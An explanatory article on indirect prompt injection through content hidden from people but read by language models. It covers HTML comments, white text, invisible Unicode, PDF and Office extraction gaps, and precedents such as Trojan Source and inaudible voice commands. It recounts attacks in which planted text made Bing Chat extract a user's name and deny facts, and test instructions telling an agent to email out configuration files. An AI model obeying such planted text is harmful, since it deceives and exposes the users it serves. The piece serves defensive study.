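# Indirect prompt injection through hidden content: how data that people cannot see changes what a language model does

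## What indirect prompt injection is, and what "hidden" means

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. Someone plants text in a web page, document, email or other material that the model will later read on another person's behalf, and the text changes the model's behaviour in ways that person did not ask for. The text can be visible, or it can be hidden where software reads it but people do not see it, such as in a comment in a page's code, in white letters on a white background, or in a metadata field. Prompt injection, the wider family of attacks, ranks first in the 2026 list of risks for such software from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

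### A page with two prices

Suppose a council charges £52 a year to collect garden waste, and its web page shows that price in large type. The page's code also contains the sentence "There is no charge for this service", which a style rule keeps off the screen. A resident asks an AI assistant what the council charges. The assistant fetches the page and answers that collection is free.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. It reads them as a single sequence, the context window, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes an answer by repeating this step. Suppose the sequence in the council case is 1,300 tokens long. The first 370 are standing instructions, written by the company that runs the assistant, on how to answer questions about local services. The resident's question takes up 20. The model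 then produces a 10-token request to fetch the council's page. The program around the model recognises the request, downloads the page, reduces it to text (this step is extraction) and appends the result, which is 900 tokens long. The off-screen sentence that determined the answer takes up 13 of those tokens, or one per cent of the model's total input.

Each part of the sequence has a label, called its role, that shows where it came from. The company's instructions have the role "system", the question "user", the model's output "assistant" and the fetched page "tool". A tool is any function that the program will run when the model's output requests it, such as fetching a page, sending an email or making a payment. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that each result is added to the sequence and the next output can trigger another action. The tool label marks all 900 tokens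 as coming from a fetched page, but it does not separate the 13 from the other 887. If extraction has removed the page's styling, nothing else separates them either, and the model receives the two prices in two sentences with the same status.

The hidden sentence may not be an attack. Perhaps the council collected garden waste for free until last spring, and an editor hid the old paragraph instead of deleting it. The resident would get the same wrong answer, but it is an injection only if somebody put the sentence there for a model to read.

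### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He uses it for developers' mistake of joining their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treating the model's response as if a firm boundary had separated the two. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who overrides the developer's instructions by typing something into the chat. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST distinguishes the direct and indirect forms by what the attacker controls. A direct attacker can send queries to the model, while an indirect attacker controls an outside resource that the model takes in as it runs, and need never interact with the application. NIST adds that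 the indirect attacker is a third party and that in many cases the person harmed is the user.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection to the research literature in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model, and they asked what happens when it is someone else. Their main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could read the page the user had open in the Edge browser. They put instructions in HTML comments, parts of a page's code that browsers do not display, and opened the pages from their own machine so that the public would not encounter them. In one session, the planted text was meant to draw out the user's real name. When the researcher playing the user asked about tomorrow's weather, Bing Chat answered and then began asking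 about the user's plans and work. It later used what it had learned to push a link. In another test, the planted instructions led Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

They also built mock applications with tools for search, email, an address book and memory. In one of these, a comment in the source of a Wikipedia page on Einstein led the model to fetch a second, longer set of instructions from elsewhere. Attacks on code completion were less successful. Injections placed in a software package worked in small examples but were much less effective inside larger programs.

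These demonstrations show that the attack was possible on systems of early 2023, but not how often it worked. Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates, which they thought were hard to define for a conversation that changes with every turn. However, they remark that their prompts often worked on the first attempt.

The arrangement has more parties than a direct attack, and each sees a different part of it. In the council case:

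| Party | Supplies | Can see |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | the off-screen sentence | the page and its code, but normally neither the question nor the answer |
| Resident (the user) | the question | the answer, and the page as displayed if she opens it |
| Company running the assistant (the operator) | the standing instructions and the program around the model | the whole sequence of tokens, if it keeps logs |
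| Council | the rest of the page | the page as displayed, and its code if somebody looks |

The attacker cannot see what the model does unless the planted text also makes it send something back, for instance by putting the user's details into a web address that the attacker controls. The operator is in the best position to see the planted sentence, but a log of the extracted text would contain two prices and no sign that one of them never appeared on a screen.

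In every such case, the attacker has no right to direct the assistant. This is the core of the definition in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), which describes instructions in external content that gain influence over an application although their source has "no legitimate authority to direct the system". Wording alone cannot settle who has that authority. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) give the example of a document containing a request to send the completed report to a certain address. That request is material to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

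Both works define the attack by its planted instructions, but the council's second sentence is a false statement about a price. It fits the broader definition at the head of this section, which covers any planted text that changes the model's behaviour. To meet the narrower definition, the off-screen sentence would have to tell the assistant to report a price of zero. Chang and colleagues describe almost exactly that case, an invoice for $500 with a planted instruction to report $50.

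### A formal statement

Let d be a file. Write V(d) for what a person sees of it and M(d) for what the model receives after extraction. Hidden content is whatever M(d) has and V(d) lacks:

H(d) = M(d) \ V(d)

For the council page, V(d) contains "£52", M(d) contains both "£52" and "no charge", and H(d) is the 13-token sentence. (V(d) is really an image on a screen and M(d) a run of tokens, so the subtraction only makes sense once someone has written the visible page out as text.)

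Now hold the user's question q and the operator's instructions fixed. A model does not have one answer to a question; it has a probability distribution over answers. The hidden content steers the model if that distribution changes when the model gets M(d) in place of V(d):

P(answer | q, M(d)) ≠ P(answer | q, V(d))

Strictly, almost any extra token will nudge some probability somewhere, so the bare inequality is too easy to satisfy. A tester needs an outcome to count. Let A be the event that the answer tells the resident there is no fee. Suppose the assistant answers the question 100 times from M(d) and 100 times from V(d), and A occurs 64 times in the first batch and once in the second. Then the estimated effect of the hidden content on A is

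P(A | q, M(d)) − P(A | q, V(d)) = 0.64 − 0.01 = 0.63

Security researchers call the first term, 64 per cent, the attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which the model did what the planted text was meant to make it do. This rate depends on the choice of A. The same 200 runs would have given other figures if the tester had counted only answers that never mention £52, or any answer that mentions both prices. The largest difference between the two terms, over all possible choices of A, is the total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are.

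The comparison is flawed in practice because V(d) can also contain things that M(d) lacks. If the council had printed "£52" inside a picture and extraction dropped pictures, the model would receive only the hidden sentence about there being no charge. Its answers would then differ from those based on V(d) both because the hidden sentence was added and because the price was missing. To isolate the effect of the hidden sentence, the tester should compare M(d) with a copy of M(d) that has H(d) removed.

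Both V(d) and M(d) depend on more than the file. M(d) also depends on the software. An assistant that works from a screenshot of the page receives something close to V(d), while one that works from the raw code receives far more. V(d) also depends on the person and their equipment. A picture's text description is off-screen for a sighted reader but present for someone who uses a screen reader. Chang and colleagues therefore label content as hidden relative to a stated inspection view, including assistive technology, and do not treat metadata or accessibility fields as hidden in themselves. They also distinguish visibility from legibility. A string of encoded characters printed in the middle of a page belongs to V(d), even if no reader could tell what it means.

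For web pages, "hidden" needs a definition that a program can test. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counts a prompt as non-visible when the page's rendering suppresses or obscures it. This happens when a style rule switches the element off, its box is a pixel or less across, another element covers it, or the text is clipped away, too small to make out or too close in colour to its background. These criteria apply to the page as an ordinary browser draws it, so a reader who opens the page's source can still find every word.

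OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* states that an injection need not be visible or readable to a human as long as the model parses it. In the notation above, the text must be in M(d), whether or not it is in V(d).

### Two failures

Hidden prompt injection combines two failures that can occur separately. The first is the representation gap, the difference between what a person sees in a file and what software extracts from it. This gap keeps people from checking all the text the model receives. The second is that the model does not reliably treat data as data, so text in a fetched page can influence it as if the user had written it. NIST traces the problem to generative models combining the data and instruction channels, and David C traces it to models only ever predicting the next token.

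Visible injections show the second failure without the first. Chang and colleagues examined six publicly documented attacks on deployed systems and labelled five of them visible. They picked the six for variety, so the count does not estimate how common visible attacks are. In one visible attack, the attacker posted an issue report, which anyone could read, to a public GitHub repository and made it look like an ordinary problem. When the user asked an agent to deal with it, the agent copied information from private repositories into a public one. The one hidden attack used a skill, a file of instructions that Anthropic's Claude loads for a particular kind of job. The attacker took a legitimate skill on security practices and added instructions to run a command of the attacker's choosing. The added instructions were in Unicode characters that do not show on a screen, so a person reviewing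 the file in the ordinary way would have seen only the security advice.

Ordinary files also contain hidden content that is harmless. Web pages carry picture descriptions, notes between developers, menus that open on a click, and titles meant for search engines. Much of this reaches a model and either has no effect or improves the answer. For example, a picture description may be the only information a text-only model gets about a chart. The presence of H(d) is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

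Visible injections also work, and hiding one seems to make little difference to the user at the moment of asking. The resident asked an assistant so that she would not have to read the page, and a user who sends an agent through forty pages will read none of them. But other people do look at pages, such as the council's web editor, a moderator, or a colleague who reviews a document before it goes into a shared folder. They would probably remove a visible sentence offering free collection next to a £52 price within a week, but a hidden one could stay for years. If the resident does check the page, she sees £52 and concludes that the assistant made the figure up, because nothing she can see explains the wrong answer.

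Fixing one failure therefore leaves the other in place. If the assistant displayed every word of M(d) to the user before answering, that would close the gap, but Chang and colleagues point out that the user may still not understand or reject the hidden content. If a model instead never acted on instructions found in a fetched page, an off-screen order to report a price of zero would do nothing. The council's original sentence could still mislead that model, because it gives no order and the model would be reading it as data, as intended.

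### Control flow, and what is hidden about it

In an ordinary program, control flow is the order in which the steps run, including the choices between them. A line such as "if the fee is more than zero, take payment" is a branch, and anyone reading the code can see both the branch and its condition.

Programmers say that code has hidden control flow when it jumps somewhere without looking as though it does. The makers of Zig, a programming language designed to exclude this, list examples from other languages. In C++ or Rust, a programmer can redefine the plus sign, so what looks like addition may call a function with effects of its own. In several languages, the first of two successive function calls can raise an error that skips the second, even though the code looks as though both will run.

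Applied to language models, "hidden control flow" describes any route by which content that the user cannot see decides what the model, or the program around it, does next. It is not an established technical term. If the council's resident had an agent instead of an assistant, she could ask it to sign her up and pay whatever the fee is. An agent working from the visible page should fill in the form, call the payment tool for £52 and report back. An agent working from the extracted text might fill in the form, skip the payment because of the off-screen sentence, and report that she is enrolled. Chang and colleagues would call an attack with that aim a manipulation of tool selection. They separate it from attacks that change only the content of the actions, as the wrong price in the assistant's answer did.

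The comparison with ordinary programs has limits. Greshake and colleagues liken processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, which conveys how much an attacker may gain. But a redefined plus sign does the same thing each time, and a reader can look up its definition. No line in the agent's program makes payment depend on the council's hidden sentence. That dependence arises while the agent runs, from text that somebody outside the company wrote, and it is probabilistic, so the same agent might pay the £52 on Monday and skip it on Tuesday. David C warns developers against the code comparison for a related reason. Programmers largely defeated SQL injection, an older attack in which data typed into a web form ran as a database command, by having the database keep commands and data strictly apart. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete remedy, and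 advises limiting what a system can do once its model has gone wrong.

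## Earlier attacks on the gap between what people see and what machines read

Both failures are older than language models. In the 1990s, website owners hid text from visitors but showed it to search engines. About thirty years earlier, telephone exchanges acted on tones that callers whistled into the handset.

### Text meant only for search engines

Early search engines ranked a page largely by the words in it, so site owners hid extra words in their pages to rank higher. A page selling used cars might include the names of popular singers in white letters on a white background. Visitors couldn't see the names, but the search engine's crawler, the program that downloads pages for the index, collected them. Google's spam policies still prohibit this, along with text placed behind an image or set at font size zero. They allow hidden text that appears on a click or that serves screen readers.

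In a related trick called cloaking, a site's server sends one page to crawlers and another to people. It classifies each visitor using clues in the request, such as the browser's description of itself or the link the visitor followed. V(d) and M(d) then come from different files, so a checker who studies the code from a single download will find nothing hidden in it. The checker has to fetch the page twice, once posing as a crawler and once as a person.

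### Fonts and PDF viewers

A PDF stores its text as character codes and usually includes its own fonts, which define the shape displayed for each code. A font can display a different letter for the code that means "a". In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) made fonts with the shapes rearranged, so that readers saw one text while software that copied out the codes got another. They targeted three kinds of service that extracted the codes and ignored the fonts.

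One earlier attack targeted the software that academic conferences use to match submitted papers with reviewers by comparing vocabulary. Researchers rebuilt the INFOCOM conference's system using 114 committee members from a security conference, 2,094 of their papers and 100 other papers as test submissions. By using fonts to mask enough of a paper's characteristic words, an author could steer it to a chosen reviewer, who would see nothing odd in the file. *No more Reviewer #2* (2023) describes another method, which uses adversarial learning to adapt the paper itself until the software selects the reviewers the author wants.

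Turnitin, which checks student work for plagiarism, was another target. A scrambling font can make gibberish text display as a copied essay, so the software finds no match. A score of zero would look suspicious because honest essays share common phrases with other work, so the researchers masked only part of each of ten published papers, aiming for similarity scores of 5 to 15 per cent. Turnitin now highlights questionable characters for the instructor.

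For the search-engine test, the team masked five well-known papers with gibberish and submitted them for indexing. Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo accepted and kept them, although Yahoo!'s spam detection caught them at first. Google also indexed them, but its spam detection caught them and they later disappeared from the index. The sample was small, but each engine treated all five papers the same way.

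An obvious defence is optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image of the page, as a person would. Markwood and colleagues considered it too slow and too prone to false alarms for documents of 50,000 to 75,000 characters. They proposed drawing each character a document uses from each embedded font only once, a total of 100 to 2,000 characters, and using OCR to check that each shape matches its character code. This method still needs a list of permitted lookalikes, because OCR can mistake the Icelandic letter þ for a p.

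The same PDF can also look different to people using different viewers, even without an attack. Kuchta, Lutellier and colleagues examined real files by hand for *On the Correctness of Electronic Documents* (2018) and found that at least one popular viewer displayed 13.5 per cent of them inconsistently. They then automated the comparison, ran it on more than 230,000 documents with 11 viewers, and found 30 distinct bugs in viewers and files. In *CrackedPDFs* (2026), Thienpreecha and Subramanian cite both studies as precedents for hidden prompts. They argue that what extraction software reads from a file may matter more for security than what the user sees, because the software determines what enters the prompt.

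### Characters that do not show

Plain text allows similar tricks without a special font. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in most of the world's scripts, includes characters with no visible shape and letters from different alphabets that look identical. It also has control characters that change the order in which text appears, which writers need when they quote English in an Arabic newspaper. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four ways of using these against language software:

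| Change | On the screen | In the model's input |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | nothing | an unknown token, or a word broken into pieces |
| Homoglyph (a lookalike letter) | the usual letter | a rare or unknown character |
| Reordering | the order that the control characters produce | the order in which the file stores the text |
| Deletion | nothing, because a backspace erases the extra character | the extra character and the backspace |

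They tried these changes on eight models, five open-source and three commercial. The tasks were translation, spotting toxic comments, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, finding names, and labelling emotions. The attacker could see a model's outputs but not its internal workings. A search program tried different placements of up to five changes per text and kept the most damaging.

In one of the researchers' examples, a person saw "Send money to account 1234", but the translation model received the digits in reverse and its French version named account 4321. In another, a toxicity detector's score for an insult fell from 96.8 to 8.2 per cent, although the insult looked the same. Attempts to force a particular label on pairs of sentences succeeded up to 80 per cent of the time, but a third of attempts would have succeeded with no change because the target was sometimes the correct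 label. In the name-finding task, the success rate reached 90.2 per cent, but a single mislabelled token counted as success. Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier or on the models for names and emotions, perhaps because those systems discarded the characters before the model ran.

These models did not follow instructions, and the attacks altered characters to disrupt how the models processed a visible sentence, not to hide a second sentence from the reader. Search engines had the same weakness. Before the team reported the problem, Google returned about 990 million results for "The meaning of life" and none for the same phrase with 250 invisible characters added. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used unusual encodings to control the results for particular queries on Google, Bing and an open-source search engine.

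OCR worked better here than it had for PDFs. Boucher and colleagues rendered each altered sentence as an image, used OCR to read it back, and gave the resulting text to the translation model. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used homoglyphs. It also introduced reading errors into ordinary sentences and lowered the translation quality score by 6.2 per cent, a large loss for a service whose users are nearly all honest.

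In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson applied the reordering characters to source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler turns into a program. Software projects rely on a second programmer to review each change before accepting it. The reviewer's screen reorders the text as these characters direct, but most compilers ignore them inside comments or quoted text. The reviewer can therefore see a different program from the one the compiler processes, and both look valid.

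In one example, a reviewer sees a short banking function that begins with a comment and then subtracts 50 from Alice's balance of 100. The word "return", which ends a function, looks like part of the comment. But the file stores it after the comment, so the function stops there and the balance stays at 100. This is a severe case of what programmers call hidden control flow, because the instruction that causes the jump appears on the screen only as part of a comment.

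The attack worked in all twelve languages tested, including C, Java, Python and SQL. At the researchers' request, GitHub searched more than a billion code changes from 2021 for control characters that an author had opened but not closed inside comments or quoted text. It found 7,444 changes, of which 98.8 per cent were false alarms. Many probably came from tools that insert the characters clumsily to set the direction of text. The rest included deliberately obscured code and a security tool's test case, but no clear attack on a software project.

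Boucher and Anderson gave nineteen software suppliers 99 days' notice, and nine committed to a fix. GitHub added a warning banner and the Rust compiler began to reject the characters, while the Java team replied that the problem was one for code editors to fix. The researchers preferred a fix in the compiler because it would protect everyone downstream, whichever editor they used.

### Sounds and images

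Voice assistants extended the problem to sound. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) described recordings that sounded like noise to people but that phones recognised as commands. A speech recogniser reduces sound to a small set of acoustic features before it identifies words. The researchers preserved those features and distorted much of the rest, which people need to understand speech. They produced commands that worked on existing systems and were hard for people to understand, even when they could only observe a recogniser's outputs. With full knowledge of an open-source recogniser, they produced commands that listeners in their tests could not understand at all.

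In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang, Yan and colleagues removed the noise as well. They moved spoken commands to frequencies above 20 kilohertz, where people hear nothing. A microphone should not pass speech on from there, but its circuits are slightly non-linear, meaning that the output includes a small component proportional to the square of the input. If m(t) is the command and f the ultrasonic frequency that carries it, the input is (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft), and its square is

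(1 + m(t))² (1 + cos(4πft)) / 2

The device filters out the high-frequency part, leaving (1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²) / 2, which contains the command at ordinary speech frequencies. The recogniser then processes a command that was never audible in the room. The attack worked on Siri, Google Now, Alexa and other assistants. The team used it to start a video call on an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode and interfere with the navigation system of an Audi. However, the attacker needed a suitable loudspeaker close to the device.

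When software shrinks a picture to the size a model accepts, it can change what the picture shows. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used this to make pictures in which a person looking at the original saw sheep but the classifier received a wolf. In tests, the attack worked on both commercial image-recognition services and common software libraries.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced this to pixels that the shrinking step ignores. The simplest way to reduce a picture from 800 by 800 pixels to 200 by 200 is to copy one pixel from each block of sixteen, which uses only 6.25 per cent of the pixels. Anyone who controls those pixels controls the small picture, while a person looking at the original mostly sees the other 93.75 per cent. Other methods average over a window of pixels, but the window often has a fixed width. If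 the window is k pixels wide and the picture shrinks by a factor of r in each direction, only about k/r of the pixels in each direction count when k is less than r. With a window two pixels wide and a factor of four, three quarters of the picture is unused.

The remedy is to average over every pixel when shrinking the image. An attacker who wants to change the small picture must then change the large one enough for people to notice. This defence comes closer to closing its gap than any other in this line of work, because shrinking an image is a simple calculation that the designer is free to replace. The designer of a PDF extractor does not have that freedom, since people expect the extractor to handle whatever fonts and layouts the file contains.

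### Data taken as commands

The US telephone network of the 1960s had a different problem, because it sent its control signals down the same line as the conversation, an arrangement called in-band signalling. A tone of 2,600 hertz indicated that a long-distance line was idle, so a caller who whistled that note could take over the line and call anywhere without paying. Nothing was hidden, and the equipment worked as designed. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate circuit that callers' voices could not reach.

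SQL injection is the database version. Suppose the council's website finds a resident's account by pasting the surname she types into a command:

`SELECT fee FROM accounts WHERE surname = '[typed text]'`

This works for Ms Green. But when Mr O'Brien types his name, the apostrophe closes the quotation early, and the database treats "Brien" as part of the command and reports an error. An attacker deliberately changes the command's structure in the same way, by typing an apostrophe and then a condition that is always true, and receives every account in the table.

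A parameterised query leaves a gap where the surname will go:

`SELECT fee FROM accounts WHERE surname = ?`

The database parses this command before it processes the surname. Parsing fixes the command's structure, which is to compare one column with one value and return the fee. The program then supplies the typed text as that value. A search for Mr O'Brien returns his fee, and the database treats an attacker's SQL as a surname that no resident has. If c is the programmer's command and x the typed text, the first version runs parse(c + x), so x can affect the structure. The second runs parse(c) and applies the result to x, which prevents this for every possible x without anyone having to recognise an attack.

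Norm Hardy described a related failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills. Hardy's solution was to make users hand over a capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would then write the user's output with only the user's permission. The agent that copied private GitHub repositories into a public one was in the compiler's position, since the attacker could post an issue but not read the private code.

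### Whether prompt injection can have an equivalent fix

In his post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent to the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection, because a model has no stage at which it has finished interpreting the instructions and has not yet received the data. Role labels do not enforce that separation as the question mark in a parameterised query does, because the model has only learned to give them weight. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could have kept its two sources of authority apart, but a language model has nowhere to separate them. Training and filtering can make attacks less likely to succeed, but they give no guarantee that covers every input. He adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

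The best reply is that this argument is about the model, whereas SQL injection was fixed outside the part that interprets text. Programmers began fixing a query's structure before adding the user's data, so the database did not have to tell malicious surnames from honest ones. The program around a model can do something similar. An agent could plan its steps from the resident's request before it opens the council's page: find the fee, pay it if it is more than zero, and submit the form. The page could then supply a number for the fee but could not add a step that emails her bank details to a stranger. Some recent system designs restore a boundary along these lines.

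The reply is right about the steps of the plan but not about the values used in them. In the council case, the hidden sentence sets the fee to zero, so the agent follows the plan and skips the payment. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since a safe query still returns a false fee if someone has entered one in the database. An agent with a fixed plan also cannot do some jobs people want agents for, such as following a form's own directions, because the page has to determine the next step. David C's claim therefore holds for a model that reads untrusted text and chooses its own actions, but it is too pessimistic for a system whose designer can settle the actions in advance.

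### An interpreter that follows ordinary language

Much of the older work applies directly to today's models. Altered fonts, invisible characters and shrunken images can all deliver text to them, and in *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) the invisible characters spell out whole instructions. The older defences also carry over, but reading the page as an image still introduces OCR errors, and searching for hidden characters still produces false alarms.

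Each older attack had to suit a particular machine. The masked PDFs needed words that would raise a similarity score. The reordered code had to be valid in its programming language, and an SQL injection with a missing bracket only produces an error. These requirements helped defenders, who could ban a control character or reject input with an unbalanced quotation mark. Hidden voice commands come closest to prompt injection because they carried ordinary words. But an assistant of 2016 matched those words to a limited set of functions, and a sentence that matched none of them did little.

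A language model has no fixed command set. A planted sentence can work because of its meaning, in any wording and in many languages, so a filter cannot look for a telltale character like the apostrophe in SQL injection. The attacker does not need to know how the model works, and the sentence can work even with many spelling mistakes.

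## How hidden content gets into a model's input

Before a model receives a file, extraction turns it into text, an image or both. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) divides this step into three decisions: which parts of the file to keep (selection), whether to apply display rules, such as one that shows a figure in thousands (interpretation), and how to put a two-dimensional layout into a single order (serialisation). A browser or PDF viewer also makes these decisions when it displays a page to a person, but it may make them differently.

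### Web pages

A web page arrives as HTML, which the browser turns into a tree. Paragraphs, links and pictures are elements, the words inside them are text nodes, and developers' comments are a separate kind of node. Elements can also have attributes, such as alt text, the description of a picture that a screen reader reads aloud. Style rules, often in a separate file, tell the browser whether to draw each element, and where, in what size and in what colour. The simplest text extractors collect the text nodes and ignore the style rules.

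To test the effect, Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page about bin collections, much like the one in the garden-waste example. The page listed an annual subscription of £52 and contained six instructions for any AI assistant that read it. The first was in an HTML comment, the second was in a picture's alt text, and the third was in a block hidden by a style rule. The fourth was in white letters on a white background. The fifth was in an element one pixel across, also hidden from screen readers. The sixth was a note to AI assistants that anyone could see. Saxton then asked his own system, a set of agents he runs at home, about the bins.

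Four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary page text, with the same status as the collection days. The extractor kept only text nodes, so it dropped the comment, which is a comment node, and the alt text, which is an attribute of the picture. It had not recognised either as suspicious and would have dropped a harmless comment too. One of the four instructions that reached the model was visible on the page, so three of the five hidden ones reached it.

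The instructions asked the system to write a file, run a command, create a task, email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address, start another agent and report that the subscription was free. Saxton asked his question from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. In all three cases, the system gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did nothing else. The test shows how the text got in, but one practitioner's test of one page on one system is poor evidence of how often models resist such text. Saxton does not rely on the refusals and uses a separate program to block his agents from writing, sending or running anything once they have read a page.

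Other software would have let the comment into the model's input. As *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) explains, GitHub does not display HTML comments, but an agent that fetches the raw text of an issue or a project's README file receives them. A comment inside a code block is visible, however, because GitHub displays code blocks exactly as written. A README can also contain hidden words set as a mathematical formula in white type. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* also covers prompts placed in HTTP headers, the lines of information that a server sends ahead of a page. A person who opened the page's source would not find them.

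Agents that click buttons and fill in forms need more than the text nodes, but the raw HTML of most real sites is too long. Many agents therefore use the accessibility tree, a condensed version of the page that browsers build for screen readers. It gives each element's role, label and state. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field for a parcel's weight took more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. But many sites label their elements badly, so agent designers often combine the tree with screenshots.

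The format changes which of Saxton's instructions would reach a model. In the table below, only the text-node column shows his result. The other columns follow from how browsers normally build the tree and draw the page.

| Location of the instruction | Text nodes | Raw HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | no | yes | no | no |
| Block that a style rule switches off | yes | yes | no | no |
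| White text on white | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Picture's alt text | no | yes | yes | no |
| One-pixel element, hidden from screen readers | yes | yes | no | no |
| Visible note | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The accessibility tree excludes the switched-off block because a screen reader should not read aloud text the site has switched off. It includes the white text because colour makes no difference to a listener. It also includes the alt text, since conveying alt text is part of its purpose. A designer who changed Saxton's system from text nodes to the tree would therefore remove two hidden instructions from the model's input and add another.

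An extractor can also take visibility into account. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of web agents, shows an early Wikipedia home page as HTML and as an accessibility tree, both of which tag elements as visible. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) describes an extractor that outputs only what is on the screen, leaving out accessibility labels and hidden state. When it was run on a test page with planted hidden labels, the output contained all the visible content and none of those labels.

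An extractor catches only the kinds of hiding it checks for. The extractor in *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a defence for browser agents, reads the final style of each piece of text from the browser, including its opacity and whether the browser draws it. The prototype mainly checks opacity and font size and does not calculate colour contrast, so Saxton's white text would probably have passed.

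### PDFs

The text on a PDF page comes from a content stream, a list of drawing operators that the viewer carries out in order. The operators for the word "free" might set the font and size, set the colour to black, move to a point near the top of the page and draw four character codes. An extractor collects the codes, uses their positions to work out the spaces and reading order, and outputs plain text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian call this flattening, and it can discard coordinates, drawing settings, annotations and font details. A filter that runs afterwards then receives any hidden words without the evidence that they were invisible on the page.

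Their taxonomy sorts attacks by the layer they work at and the means of hiding. In plain words, its hidden forms are:

| Layer | Hidden by formatting | Hidden by geometry | Hidden by encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | prompts in metadata or markup | off-page text that extraction picks up | disguised characters or tokens |
| Parser | white or tiny text | clipped text, or text outside the page's bounds | encoded text that appears only on extraction |
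| Layout | formatting that hides part of the layout | text set apart from the rest of the page | a message encoded in the layout |
| Content | text that works like a comment | wording decoded from its position | acrostics and other coded wording |

Another column covers visible instructions at each layer. The layers overlap, since white text could count as a parser attack or a layout attack, but the hiding methods are distinct and need different checks.

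Formatting can hide text from people while leaving it on the page. The letters can be white, tiny, or set in text render mode 3, in which the viewer neither fills nor outlines them. Murray (2025) notes in *PhantomLint* that a reader can still select such text in a PDF viewer. Scanning software also uses mode 3 to lay searchable text over the image of a scanned page, so an extractor that discarded all invisible text would extract no text from many scanned documents.

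Promptfoo's *Phantom Token User Deception*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on language models, describes TrapDoc, an attack that inserts text of size zero between visible words. In the example, a person reads that a conference attracted 500 participants, but the extracted sentence also mentions nearly 800 attendees. The catalogue lists tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and o4-mini, but no independent reproduction.

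Attackers can hide text by placing it where the viewer does not draw it. A PDF page has a MediaBox, the full sheet, and can have a smaller CropBox, the part to display. Text inside the MediaBox but outside the CropBox does not appear on screen, but it often appears in the extracted text. Attackers can also cover text with a picture or clip it to an area of zero size.

Murray found that pdftotext, a common extraction program, ignored text outside the MediaBox, but ChatGPT could still read it. The two programs also differed on PDF layers, which are groups of content that a viewer can switch on and off. When a layer was off, pdftotext skipped it but ChatGPT read it. A company that checked incoming files with pdftotext could therefore approve a document whose hidden text its assistant would read. Murray tested 2025 software, and either program may have changed since.

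Annotations, such as sticky notes and comments, and document properties, such as the title and keywords, are stored outside the content stream. A viewer may show a note or comment only as a small icon. Extractors vary in whether they read these parts.

To study such files, Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated one-page memos, invoices, worksheets and similar documents from fourteen templates and added hidden instructions to copies of them. They varied the text's position (off the page, near the margin or inside the page) and appearance (invisible mode, tiny, white or low in contrast), and removed combinations that a reader would notice. They kept a file only if raw extraction recovered the planted text and the drawn page hid it as intended. All 9,774 files in the collection were therefore selected to have a representation gap, so their number doesn't show how often real extractors include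 hidden text in their output.

### Office files

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are compressed folders of linked XML documents, a format whose specification is more than 5,000 pages long. A file may store its words in one part and the rules for displaying them in another. Text can also be stored in speaker notes, headers, shape names, hidden rows and dozens of other places, which Li calls channels.

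Li tested ten widely used extractors to see which of these channels they read. Li first analysed the libraries' source code to find every place they could read text from. But a library may read something that the extractor never outputs, so Li then put marked text into each place and recorded which marks appeared in the output. In 19 channels, at least one extractor output text that a person would not see in the ordinary view, and in 12 others, at least one dropped text that a person would see. In the notation from the council example, the text from the 19 channels is in M(d) but not V(d), and the text from the other 12 is in V(d) but not M(d).

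Visible content can also change during extraction. In Li's main example, a budget spreadsheet stores a total of 1,000,000 with a number format that divides the displayed figure by a thousand. A person who opens the file in Excel sees $1,000, but markitdown, a popular extractor, outputs the stored 1,000,000. No text is hidden, and accountants routinely use the same format to present figures in thousands.

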